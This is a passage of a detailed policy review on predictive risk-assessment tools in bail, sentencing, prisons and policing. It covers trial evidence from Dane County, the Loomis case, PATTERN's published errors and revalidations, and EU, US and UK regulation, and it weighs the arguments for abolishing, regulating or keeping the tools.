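Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a judge made as many errors with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) as without it. The judge agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often when it was available, but still went against it in about a quarter of those cases. Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient in line with the PSA, and the two shifts cancelled out.

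The gap between men and women widened from 5.5 to 12 points. Imai and colleagues call this suggestive, but with only 400 women in the sample, the change could be due to chance. They report no substantial effect on racial differences. The gap between white and non-white defendants fell from 3.9 to 1.3 points, but the margin of error on that change is about 8 points either way. The early data are therefore consistent with the tool widening the gap by 5 points or narrowing it by 10.

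Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, showing judges the PSA reduced release without cash bail from 58% to 45%. But among all defendants, 28% offended again before their case ended when judges saw the PSA, compared with 27% when judges did not see it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

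The researchers offer two explanations but are sure of neither. The PSA may have sorted defendants poorly by risk in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only somewhat more often than people with low scores. Or cash bail may not deter people from offending or missing court. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that applied to the group with a score of 5, imposing cash bail on 13 more people in every 100 would prevent less than one offence or missed hearing. If this second explanation is right, even a perfect prediction would have achieved little, because either bail decision would have led to nearly the same result.

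*Man and machine* found no sign so far that judges defer to algorithms, which legal scholars often worry about. In one laboratory study it cites, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. The review also describes research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, a minority of whom made better decisions than an algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence against an adult or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct. Forcing every judge to follow the score would prevent both the harmful overrides and the useful ones.

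### What the reviews find, and what would settle the matter

Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, reviewed studies of how racial and ethnic disparities change when courts and other agencies adopt a risk assessment tool. Their search through July 2023 found 21 articles on 13 tools, most of them for pretrial decisions. Ten articles reported that the tool neither created nor worsened disparities, eight reported that it reduced them, and three reported that it had a disparate impact. Only one of those three was rated as a strong study.

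The count of articles is favourable to the tools, and Lawson and colleagues conclude that they can help to reduce disparities, but they also judge the research to be of low quality. A study may find no worsening because it is too small to detect any, as the interim figures from Dane County show, so the ten neutral articles are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. In an earlier review, Viljoen and colleagues found only six articles on race and declined to draw a conclusion. Their wider analysis of 22 studies estimated that tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37%, according to *Man and machine*. That would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

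*Man and machine* makes more restrained claims than Lawson and colleagues do. It concludes that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and gives most weight to the trial in Dane County.

Lawson and colleagues regard comparing decisions before and after adoption as the gold standard. This comparison supplies the baseline that many studies lack, and a racial gap among people with scores is hard to interpret without knowing how large the gap was before. But on its own, the comparison has the same weakness as the federal study, because anything else that changed at the same time may be responsible. A better design would introduce the tool in many counties in a random order, so that the counties still waiting show what would have happened without it.

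Randomising whole courts also avoids a problem in trials that randomise cases, where a judge who sees scores in half of their cases may learn from them and change how they decide the other half. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County cases to simulate several judges and showed that the measured effect on decisions depends on which judges see the scores and how often.

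Such a trial would need roughly 15,000 cases to reliably detect a 4-point change in the racial gap at Dane County's bail rates, and more if it randomised courts instead of individual cases. It would need to run for several years, because Kentucky's early gains had mostly gone by 2016. It would also need to record days in jail and later arrests by race, as well as the judge's ruling. It should include places with lenient judges and places with harsh ones, because the same tool could increase jailing where judges are more lenient than its recommendations, as in Dane County, and reduce it where they are harsher, as in Utah.

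## Transparency and accountability

Transparency concerns what people can find out about a tool, while accountability concerns who has to answer for it and what happens when it is wrong. Either can exist without the other. A prison service could publish its whole formula and still refuse to correct anyone's score, while an inspector with access to a secret formula could order police to stop using it.

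Accountability tends to fail when several organisations share a decision. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes a case that involved face recognition rather than prediction. Police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she spent more than five months in jail. The software's maker said officers must corroborate any match. The police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI, but did not apologise to Lipps.

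### Four kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | Who most needs it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a tool is in use | The people it scores, voters, elected officials | Ask questions, object, refuse to fund it |
| The formula | Defence lawyers, courts, other developers | Recalculate a score and see which facts count |
| The data and test results | Researchers, auditors | Check how well the tool predicts, and for whom |
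| The reasons for one person's score | That person and whoever decides the case | Find wrong facts, or argue that the case is an exception |

An agency can make any one of these disclosures without the others. ProPublica never saw the COMPAS formula, but with scores and arrest records it could still compare error rates by race. A defendant can't learn from county-wide error rates why he scored 8. Someone who doesn't know that a tool exists can't ask for the other disclosures. A driver in Montana, for example, learned of the Border Patrol's role only from a document in his prosecution.

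### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS charts that put him at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

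Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. He said he could not test their accuracy because Northpointe would not reveal how it weighted his answers. He also objected that the sentence was not individualised, because the scores described a group, and that the tool took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims in 2016. It said that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records used to calculate the scores. It held that the sentence was individualized enough because the judge had weighed other facts too. It also said that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him, and that including sex made the scores more accurate.

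The court's answer on accuracy is the weakest, because a defendant who can check the facts entered into the tool still can't check how the tool uses them. Suppose a federal prison official records ten criminal history points for a man who has nine. The published table for PATTERN, the federal prison tool, shows that this error adds 8 points to his general score, which could move him from 38 (low risk) to 46 (medium). Without such a table, a COMPAS defendant who found a similar mistake could not show that it affected his result.

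The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may use them to help decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison or whether supervision in the community would be safe, as long as the score doesn't settle the matter. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

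- Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
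- Northpointe developed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that these warnings would do little, because they don't specify how serious each problem is and judges cannot find out. A judge who reads that the scores may be unfair to minorities still doesn't know whether to discount an 8 to a 7 or ignore it. The requirement that judges give reasons independent of the scores is also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and an appeal court can't test that claim.

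Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. She would have let Northpointe file a brief, but the majority refused. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court put the burden on the prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, complained that nobody had shown the service's risk tools to work for Indigenous people. A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, and the court declared that the service had broken this duty by using the tools without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong, which Loomis could hardly have done for his own score without the formula.

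### The trade-secret defence

Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The company argues that it paid to develop COMPAS and would lose its business if anyone could copy the formula. However, its user guide includes everything in the violent recidivism formula except the weights. The score combines current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education.

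Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a privilege for trade secrets. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking unfair advantage, and a defendant is not a competitor. If a company has a genuine secret, the judge can issue a protective order that lets the defence's experts examine the formula and forbids them to use it for anything else. A privilege encourages companies to claim secrecy for anything that might embarrass them.

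Wexler also publicised the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record whom the parole board turned down after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his form, but because the weights were secret, he could not prove how much it had raised the score.

Courts have disagreed on similar claims about software that analyses DNA. A California appeal court let a developer withhold its source code in *People v. Chubbs* (2015). In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to the same company's code under a protective order. The New Jersey approach seems better suited to risk scores, whose weights would fit on a page or two. But each defendant would still need a lawyer and an expert, and a protective order would stop them from telling the next defendant what they had found. A county could avoid the problem by buying a tool only if the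 seller publishes the formula, or by using the PSA, whose points are already public.

Another argument for secrecy is that people would game a published formula. This argument is weak for most recidivism tools, because a defendant can't change his age or past convictions, and a federal prisoner who lowers his PATTERN score by completing courses is doing what Congress wanted. It is stronger for place-based policing, because a burglar who knew which boxes police would visit that night could avoid them, though police could still publish old maps.

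### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin proposes a more thorough remedy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that courts should use only models simple enough for people to read, instead of having experts explain secret or complicated ones. An explanation of such a model is a second model that approximates the first. If the two agree for 90% of people, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody can tell which. Rudin counts ProPublica's regression linking race to COMPAS scores as a misleading explanation of this kind.

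Rudin and two colleagues argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that combining a long questionnaire with a secret formula hides clerical mistakes. In the Broward County data, they found people with long, serious criminal records and very low COMPAS scores. Staff may have entered something incorrectly, or COMPAS may give past crimes little weight. If the scores came from a public points table, a lawyer could determine which explanation was right in minutes.

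Rules short enough to fit on a card have predicted as well as COMPAS in Broward County, despite the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. Complicated models may still predict better with richer data, such as the text of case files. A readable model can also be unfair, for example if its developer used data that count arrests as crimes. The developer still has to choose one table of points from dozens that are equally accurate, and readers cannot tell from the points alone whether they were calculated correctly.

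### PATTERN's record

PATTERN meets most of Rudin's demands. Its points are public, and Prison Legal News' *The U.S. Department of Justice Creates Risk Assessment Tool* describes an online calculator that shows how each factor raises or lowers a score. The stakes are high because prisoners' earned credits normally lead to earlier release only for those at minimum or low risk, and anyone else has to petition the warden.

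The First Step Act (GovInfo) also makes the Attorney General responsible for the tool, in consultation with an Independent Review Committee and several agencies. Every year the Attorney General must validate the tool statistically, check that it responds to changes prisoners can make, look for unwarranted disparities between groups, and publish the results.

The National Institute of Justice says that, in response to public comment, the department removed two items thought to worsen racial disparities before the tool came into use in January 2020. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, checked the data and computer code during the first annual review. They found three rows of wrong points in the published tables. For instance, a woman with the longest criminal record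 got 20 points for it on the violence scale instead of 10.

The more fundamental mistakes were in the data the developers used to set the points. They had measured age at release, although staff score prisoners by their age at assessment. They had counted people who started a course as having completed it, and treated each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. Nobody could have found these mistakes from the published table. When the consultants corrected the data and ran the model again, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

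The corrected model changed the risk category of 14,170 people, or 11% of everyone in custody on 28 November 2020. The mistakes had helped some prisoners and harmed others. Among men, 2,793 moved from medium to low risk and 2,337 moved from low to medium or high.

The department was slow to act on this. It announced it would reassess all 14,170 people, then amended the report to say that for now it would correct only the misprinted points, which affected 1,745 people. It said nobody's ability to earn credits had suffered, because the pandemic had stopped most courses. But the same report says officials had used PATTERN scores to help decide who could leave prison for home confinement during the pandemic. A year later, WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win* (2022) reported that about 14,000 people were still in the wrong category.

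The corrected version, 1.3, took effect in spring 2022. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (December 2021), which introduced it, reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 and found that a given score still meant different things for different groups. The Justice Department therefore raised the cut-off for low risk on the general scale and left the violence scale unchanged. NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released* (2022) reported the department's estimate that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might now qualify as minimum or low risk.

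Moving the cut-off lets more people qualify but does not change the scores. The newest review, published by the National Institute of Justice in August 2024, followed people for three years after their release in fiscal year 2019. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each group's chance of reoffending and that of white prisoners with the same score. A minus sign means that PATTERN overstates the group's risk compared with white prisoners, and an asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

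| | Any reoffending, men | Any reoffending, women | Violence, men | Violence, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

The general scale overstated Black prisoners' risk by more than it had in the previous review. Among men who did not reoffend, it rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. The violence scale understates Black men's risk, so calibrating both scales would lower their general scores and raise their violence scores. Because the higher of a prisoner's two risk levels counts, some Black men would still not get a lower level. The department hopes to predict reconviction instead of rearrest, but it does not know when the data will be ready. Another option is the penalised version that Hester and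 colleagues tested.

### Where PATTERN's accountability runs out

The credibility of annual reviews depends on who carries them out. Hester and Labrecque started as outside critics of PATTERN, then helped to rebuild it and have since reviewed their own version. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, call their study the tool's first external validation, although two of the three were the department's consultants. They have continued to report the tool's unequal predictions, so there is no sign that they have been lenient. A reviewer who had no part in building the tool would still be more convincing.

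The reviews have also tested PATTERN only on people released before it came into use, by calculating what their scores would have been. The next review should be the first to include prisoners whom staff actually scored. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, still lists the August 2024 review as the latest, but concludes that the department has met its duty to validate the tool every year. A separate duty to report annually to Congress expired in 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by March 2026.

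GAO's auditors examined how prisons use the tool and found problems that a statistical review would miss. Completing courses lowers a prisoner's score, but 10 of the 16 prisoners whose files GAO examined had spent more than two years on the waiting list for at least one programme. Participation records were also unreliable. One file showed a prisoner starting and finishing a course on the same day, although the course normally takes six to nine months. GAO made six recommendations, and its follow-up page still listed all six as open in July 2026. In September the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act office that reports directly to its director.

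Courts have offered prisoners little relief. Frank Delorenzo, serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery, argued from the published points that no number of courses could lower him to low risk before his release. Judge Robert Ballou (2025) dismissed the case in *Delorenzo v. Nunley*. He held that the law promises prisoners a meaningful chance to reduce their risk level, not their sentence, and Delorenzo's general score of 55 was one point above the medium band.

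That calculation leaves out Delorenzo's violence score, which was 40, nine points above the top of the medium band. Courses, work programmes and drug treatment together can lower that score by at most eight points. The higher of the two risk levels counts, so Delorenzo would still have been at high risk overall after the single work programme that the judge suggested. Anyone can check this against the published table, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but the table did not help Delorenzo, who had no lawyer.

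### What audits, assessments, registers and appeals would catch

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Coding mistakes, unequal error rates, staff who don't follow the rules | PATTERN's wrong weights | Tools the auditor doesn't know about |
| Impact assessment before use | A bad choice of purpose, data or outcome | Chicago's list for protecting likely victims, which gave no score to shooting victims without an arrest | Faults that appear only in use |
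| Public register | Secret use | Police stops prompted by hidden travel algorithms | Whether a listed tool works |
| Right of appeal | Wrong facts about one person | Rodríguez's form | Errors spread across a whole group |

An audit can be no more reliable than the records it tests against, and uneven arrest records can make an unfair tool look fair. Auditors also need the power to get data and to make someone act on their findings.

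Impact assessments have a different weakness because the agency that wants the tool usually writes them. Avon and Somerset Police in England had an ethics group to review its AI systems. In answer to a 2023 records request, the force said the group had never met about a model because no model had raised potential ethical issues (Cardoso, 2026, *Police use of AI*). Evidently, someone had decided that the models raised no such issues before the group could discuss them.

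Appeals work only for people who know they have a score and can see the reasons for it. They also demand work from the people with the least time and money to do it. A regulator could learn more from appeals by collecting their results, since fifty successful appeals over the same item on a form would point to a fault in the tool.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines several of these safeguards. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help law enforcement authorities assess how likely a person is to offend, reoffend or become a victim. The Act bans a narrower group of predictions.

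Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for quality and possible bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system complies before selling it. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, with some exceptions.

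These duties would have exposed many of the problems with PATTERN, because a developer who documents how each variable was measured is likely to notice that age at release differs from age at assessment. The public would benefit less, because the Act's EU register of high-risk systems puts police tools in a closed section that only the Commission and national authorities can read.

It is also unclear which systems the Act covers. The list refers to risks to or from individuals, so software that only forecasts where crime will occur appears to fall outside it. The Act also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and a score sheet whose points came from a regression is a borderline case.

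None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the Act as passed in 2024, public authorities had until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

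### American federal and state rules

No comparable statute covers the whole United States. For federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Law enforcement's crime forecasts and risk assessments of individuals are presumed to be high-impact.

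The memorandum gave agencies a year to test such systems in advance, write impact assessments, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal, or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement or decide that a system is not high-impact. The 2024 memorandum that it replaced also required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. Neither memorandum applies to state courts or city police, which use most of the tools.

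States have filled some of the gap. A 2019 Idaho law opens the records behind pretrial risk tools, including the data used to build and validate them, to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants can see all the calculations behind their own scores, and developers cannot invoke trade secrecy to block requests for evidence in a criminal case. The law covers three of the four kinds of disclosure in detail and makes the fourth, disclosing that a tool is in use, hard to avoid. But it applies only before trial, so it would not help a defendant in Loomis's position or a prisoner in Rodríguez's.

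A California law from the same year requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools regularly and publish information about them, and requires the state's judicial council to report on outcomes and possible bias. Unlike Idaho's law, which relies on a defendant or researcher to examine a tool, California's requires testing whether or not anyone asks for it. However, it gives a defendant less to use in court.

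### Britain's police and Police.AI

In England and Wales, police adopted AI tools before anyone had a full list of them. Cardoso, who works for the civil liberties group Liberty, reports that Probable Futures, a university research project, published a map in 2026 showing more than 70 in use. The count covers AI in general, so it does not show how many make predictions about people or places. The government's register of algorithms is compulsory for central departments but not for police forces, which is presumably why outsiders had to compile a list.

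A register might have informed people in Bristol about the predictive models used there. The city council and Avon and Somerset Police fed data on more than 90% of the city's population into a database for models that gave risk scores to adults and children. The data included mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. Liberty's *Predictive policing* says that the council used two of the models for years to assess the risk of child sexual and criminal exploitation, and shut them down after staff called them "not fit for operational use". A police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must know how and why the force was making such predictions, but nobody told the people of Bristol about them.

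All chief constables in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 promising transparent, accountable and responsible use of AI. The covenant is voluntary, and Liberty says they have not kept it. At the start of 2026 the government created Police.AI, a national body with the expertise to examine police systems. Liberty wants it to become an independent regulator that can enforce testing before use, a traceable record of each decision, a named person responsible for each decision, and a right for those affected to know and object. Police.AI does not have those powers. It must also help the 43 forces adopt AI, so as a regulator it would be judging tools it had helped to introduce.

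## Abolish, regulate or keep: the arguments

British campaigners agree that police prediction tools are not properly checked, but disagree about the remedy. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory, yet asks for compulsory independent testing and a ban only on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* campaign seeks to ban all crime-predicting police technology. Both groups think the underlying data are biased, but they differ on whether testing could ever make a tool built on those data acceptable.

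### The case for abolition

American opposition to pretrial tools grew quickly. In 2017 several organisations of defence lawyers still supported them, and Green (2018) quotes their statement that concerns about racial bias "should not be used to deter the use of pretrial risk assessment". In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights groups declared that courts should stop using the tools. They expected many courts to keep using them anyway, so they added conditions, including that a tool may recommend release but never detention. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk assessment for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. Cherson (2022), in *Policy Position Brief*, also opposed the tools on behalf of the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it.

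The argument these groups share runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk assessment tools learn from records that unequal policing and prosecution have shaped.
2. No change to the data, the formula or the rules of use can remove the resulting unfairness.
3. Courts and police should not base decisions about liberty on a tool whose unfairness nobody can remove.

European campaigners want predictive policing banned. Statewatch and its partners studied police systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, and *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (Wahl, 2025) summarises their reasons for wanting a ban: the systems lead to racial and economic profiling, they have unjust consequences, and police keep them secret, so people cannot challenge the results. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (February 2025) found that at least 33 UK police forces had used predictive tools.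 According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*, 32 of them had used place-based tools and 11 person-based ones, so about ten had used both. Amnesty also argues that the tools undermine the presumption of innocence, an objection that better data would not answer. By June 2026 it was calling for a ban on AI risk profiling more generally (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026).

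The argument depends on the second premise. Secrecy does not support it, because a legislature can order agencies to publish their formulas, as Idaho's did. The best support comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. The paper examines eight systems, including COMPAS, that use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them. It describes seven recurring flaws, most of which would remain even if the police treated everyone alike. A good forecast may not lead to a good decision, because it does not show what jail or treatment would achieve. The recorded outcome differs from the one people care about, and the people a tool scores differ from those in its training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Technical corrections do not eliminate unequal results between groups. Proper appeals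 use up the time and money that the tool was supposed to save, and people adapt their behaviour to whatever the tool measures.

Wang and colleagues conclude that redesign cannot easily avoid these flaws, and that developers should have to prove their tools harmless. This is easier to defend than the claim that repair is impossible. PATTERN's new cut-off, for example, partly repaired the tool by allowing more Black men to qualify for early release, although the general scale still overstated their risk. The argument that the flaws are hard to fix is also more convincing for some predictions than for others. Nobody knows how to correct drug arrest data for where police patrol, whereas courts record missed hearings themselves, so those records don't depend on patrols.

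### What would replace the tools

Mayson makes the main objection to abolition, which is that judges without a tool rely on the same arrest records and have prejudices that are harder to examine. An auditor can run a formula on 10,000 files, alter one fact in each and see which scores change, but can't test a judge this way. Judges have to give reasons in open court, but those may not be their real reasons.

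Abolitionists reply that courts have more than two options, because a legislature can reduce the number of cases that require a prediction. Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023 and made release the default. Courts there can detain someone only after a hearing and only for certain charges or risks. Illinois still allows courts to use risk tools, but forbids them to detain anyone on the basis of a tool alone.

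Release by default can free more people than a risk assessment tool would, but with more rearrests. In a hypothetical county, judges jail 160 people on minor charges, 40 of whom would be rearrested if released. Release by default would free all 160. A tool could instead select the 80 with the lowest risk for release, 12 of whom would be rearrested, and leave the other 80 in jail.

| | Released | Rearrested after release | Jailed who would not have been rearrested |
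|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' current decisions | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Release the 80 with the lowest scores | 80 | 12 | 52 |
| Release by default | 160 | 40 | 0 |

Compared with release by default, the tool prevents 28 rearrests but also jails 52 people who would not have been rearrested. Someone who finds that unacceptable for minor charges would reject the tool, however accurate it is compared with the judges. A defender of the tool can answer that the offences behind the 28 rearrests would have had victims too, at least when they are not drug or similar offences.

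Another option is to help people without predicting what they will do. In a randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, researchers including Sharad Goel found that text-message reminders to public defenders' clients cut warrants for missed court dates by about a fifth. Reminders are cheap enough for a court to send to everybody. In Britain, Statewatch's Sofia Lyall wants the government to fund welfare services instead of prediction, although she has no comparable trial showing how much crime that would prevent.

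These replies work for most minor cases. They are weaker when a man is charged with attempted murder and the law lets the court detain him as dangerous. Somebody then has to judge how dangerous he is, which again raises the question of whether a tool would do better than unaided discretion. In 2018 the civil rights groups proposed a full hearing with a defence lawyer, which gives the judge better information but still requires a prediction. Police departments face a similar difficulty because they have to decide where to send patrols. If a city bans the software, a crime analyst will probably choose the streets using a map of last month's burglaries.

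### The case for regulation

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, proposes judging an algorithm by its effects in the world and not by accuracy scores or fairness measures. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he discusses the book *Algorithmic Realism*, which argues that data scientists should take this approach. The idea goes back to a summer project in Memphis, where Green's team built a model to predict which run-down properties the city should repair or demolish. The city had no money to do either, and the website that displayed the results soon stopped working because nobody had the resources to maintain it.

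Applied to courts and police, Green's test supports this argument:

1. A tool is good or bad according to what it does to people.
2. Its effects depend on local rules, staff and services as well as on the formula.
3. Governments can test those effects and set those rules.
4. So governments should allow a tool where tests show that it helps, and withdraw it where they do not.

The second premise fits the evidence from courts well, since judges in Dane County and Utah diverged from the PSA in opposite directions. Green (2020) argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that even "fair" algorithms can reinforce discrimination, because treating people by the same formula does not change the unequal conditions that produced their records. Green wants structural reform instead of these tools. Judging tools by their effects can therefore support abolishing them, if the effects are bad enough.

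The R Street Institute is more favourable towards predictive policing, which it would "adopt with caution". Its best evidence for place-based prediction comes from risk terrain modelling, a method that maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings where crime tends to occur. Evaluations in several cities found that measures tailored to the places it identified reduced crime. But when a police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built its own statistical model, a randomised evaluation found no meaningful fall in property crime. A 2024 review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strongest standard of evidence.

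R Street contrasts two ways of using person-based predictions. Focused deterrence gives the people at highest risk a direct warning and offers of help, and a review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes clearly reduced violence. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office repeatedly sent deputies to visit people an algorithm had flagged, some of them children. Former deputies said they had orders to pressure these people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office agreed to pay them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and permanently ended the programme.

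R Street attributes the contrast to openness, due process and the offer of help, not to the data. That is plausible, but the success of focused deterrence programmes does not show that software chooses people better, because these programmes often choose them by asking officers and caseworkers who is involved in current feuds. R Street similarly concedes that place-based tools have succeeded largely by reproducing ordinary hot-spot policing.

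R Street argues that before an agency sends out patrols based on a predictive policing tool, it should have independent proof that the tool works, open data, bias audits by outsiders, written criteria for flagging people and places, limits on how long it keeps data, and external oversight. R Street also prefers models that people can read to proprietary ones, and wants predictions to inform officers' judgement without replacing it.

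Abolitionists object that such conditions usually arrive late or not at all. Chicago's list ran for seven years before the city closed it. Testing a tool's effects in use also exposes people to it before it is proven. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the economist Jens Ludwig proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to weigh the costs and benefits of police technology. Drug regulators allow trials of unproven drugs on people, but in stages and with the participants' consent. A defendant cannot realistically refuse to take part in a court's experiment. Trials are therefore easiest to justify when the tool can lead only to release or an offer of help, which is close to the condition the civil rights groups set in 2018.

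### The case for keeping the tools and improving them

The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* asks how judges should decide whom to detain if they give up cash bail. The law professor Christopher Slobogin argues in *Just Algorithms* (2021) that well-made tools can help to reduce incarceration. He would allow only those that satisfy three principles. A tool must fit the legal question, so a score that predicts any arrest within three years doesn't help a court decide whether someone will be violent before trial. It must also be valid, which requires testing, and fair.

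Slobogin and Goel examined the usual criticisms of the tools in a chapter they wrote with Jennifer Skeem and Ravi Shroff. Their side of the dispute has a simple argument:

1. As long as the law lets courts detain people who may flee or offend, somebody has to predict who will.
2. Statistical tools usually predict at least as well as people do, and others can test and correct them.
3. So a court that drops its tool will go on predicting, with less accuracy or less scrutiny.

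Goel adds that a tool need not dictate the policy, because the court still decides how much risk justifies detention.

An abolitionist can reject the first premise by attacking preventive detention itself. More often, critics accept the argument but doubt that it matters, since judges with scores have mostly decided about as well as judges without them. Defenders reply that courts have used the tools badly and that better design can change decisions, as Kentucky's recommendations for lenient bail did. But judges learned nothing new about risk from those recommendations, so a rule recommending release for every minor charge might have worked just as well without a score.

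New Jersey is a larger example. It almost eliminated cash bail in 2017 and gave judges the PSA, and its pretrial jail population fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Part of that fall came before the reform took effect, and the state changed its arrest and detention procedures at the same time, so nobody can say how much the scores contributed.

In *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, Chohlas-Wood (2026), a former director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, sees an opportunity for technology to help overstretched public employees carry out reforms. Many of the city's reforms have stalled. For example, a federal monitor still finds problems with police stops, and many emergency calls that qualify for a diversion programme never get its services. Politics and staffing explain some of this, but reforms also require employees to examine cases more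 closely and consider more alternatives, and the city cannot afford to hire enough people to do that.

Such help does not have to involve forecasting. Patternizr, which Chohlas-Wood helped to build for the New York police, looks for reported burglaries, robberies and thefts that the same person may have committed. Because it links past crimes, the objection to punishing people for predicted behaviour does not apply. A wrong link could still lead detectives to the wrong person.

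### The EU's ban, clause by clause

The European Union has gone further than most governments towards abolition, but its ban is narrow. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published guidelines on how to read it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if three conditions hold together:

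1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. It relies solely on profiling that person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

The first condition makes both sellers and police responsible. It can also apply to private companies that do police work. The guidelines give the example of a bank that is legally required to screen customers for money laundering.

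The second condition limits the ban to predictions that an individual will commit a crime. Predictions of administrative offences therefore remain lawful, assessments of companies are normally exempt, and predictions of who will become a victim fall outside the ban.

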